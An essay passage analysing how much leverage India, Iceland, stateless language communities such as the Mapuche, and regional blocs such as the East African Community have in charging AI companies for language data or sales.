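A company will usually pay to stay in a market if leaving would cost it more. It would be unlikely to leave India over a 1 per cent charge on its Indian sales, but it might leave over a 1 per cent charge on its worldwide revenue. It might also resist a charge it could easily afford, because other countries might copy India.

India's main bargaining strength is its future customers. In November 2025 OpenAI started giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. This suggests that OpenAI cares more about winning users there than about immediate revenue, and would be reluctant to leave them to Google. India also has engineers, data centre sites and a large domestic industry that could replace some foreign products. But it exports a lot to the United States, and it gave up its advertising tax when it faced the threat of American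 tariffs. The Delhi court's provisional ruling for OpenAI in ANI's case hasn't helped India's bargaining position either.

Iceland is so small that losing its subscriptions would barely affect OpenAI. It got attention partly because it was organised, had a good language technology company, and offered OpenAI a good story about saving a language. That approach works best for the first few countries to try it, because later requests for special treatment would be less newsworthy.

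Iceland also belongs to the European Economic Area, through which it generally adopts the EU's single-market rules. If the EU introduced a levy as part of those rules, Iceland could collect with the leverage of a market of some 450 million customers, whereas Fiji has no comparable bloc to rely on.

A language community without a state has the least leverage. The Mapuche, for example, can't tax OpenAI or stop it from selling in Chile, but they can withhold recordings. Meta's payments suggest that companies will pay for speech they can't scrape. The price will probably be modest, because a company that needs only a few hours of speech can look for a few willing speakers.

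Smaller countries could gain most from acting together. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda already belong to the East African Community, a customs union of about 300 million people that could set one charge across all its members. The United States would find it harder to punish a single country for a shared policy, and a company that refused to pay would lose access to the whole region's market.

The members would still be tempted to undercut one another. If the charge applied to training, Uganda could offer an exemption to attract a data centre, and the company could train there on Kenyan and Tanzanian text without paying the charge. If it applied to sales, the company would owe the same amount on every subscription it sold in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam, even if its data centre were in Uganda.
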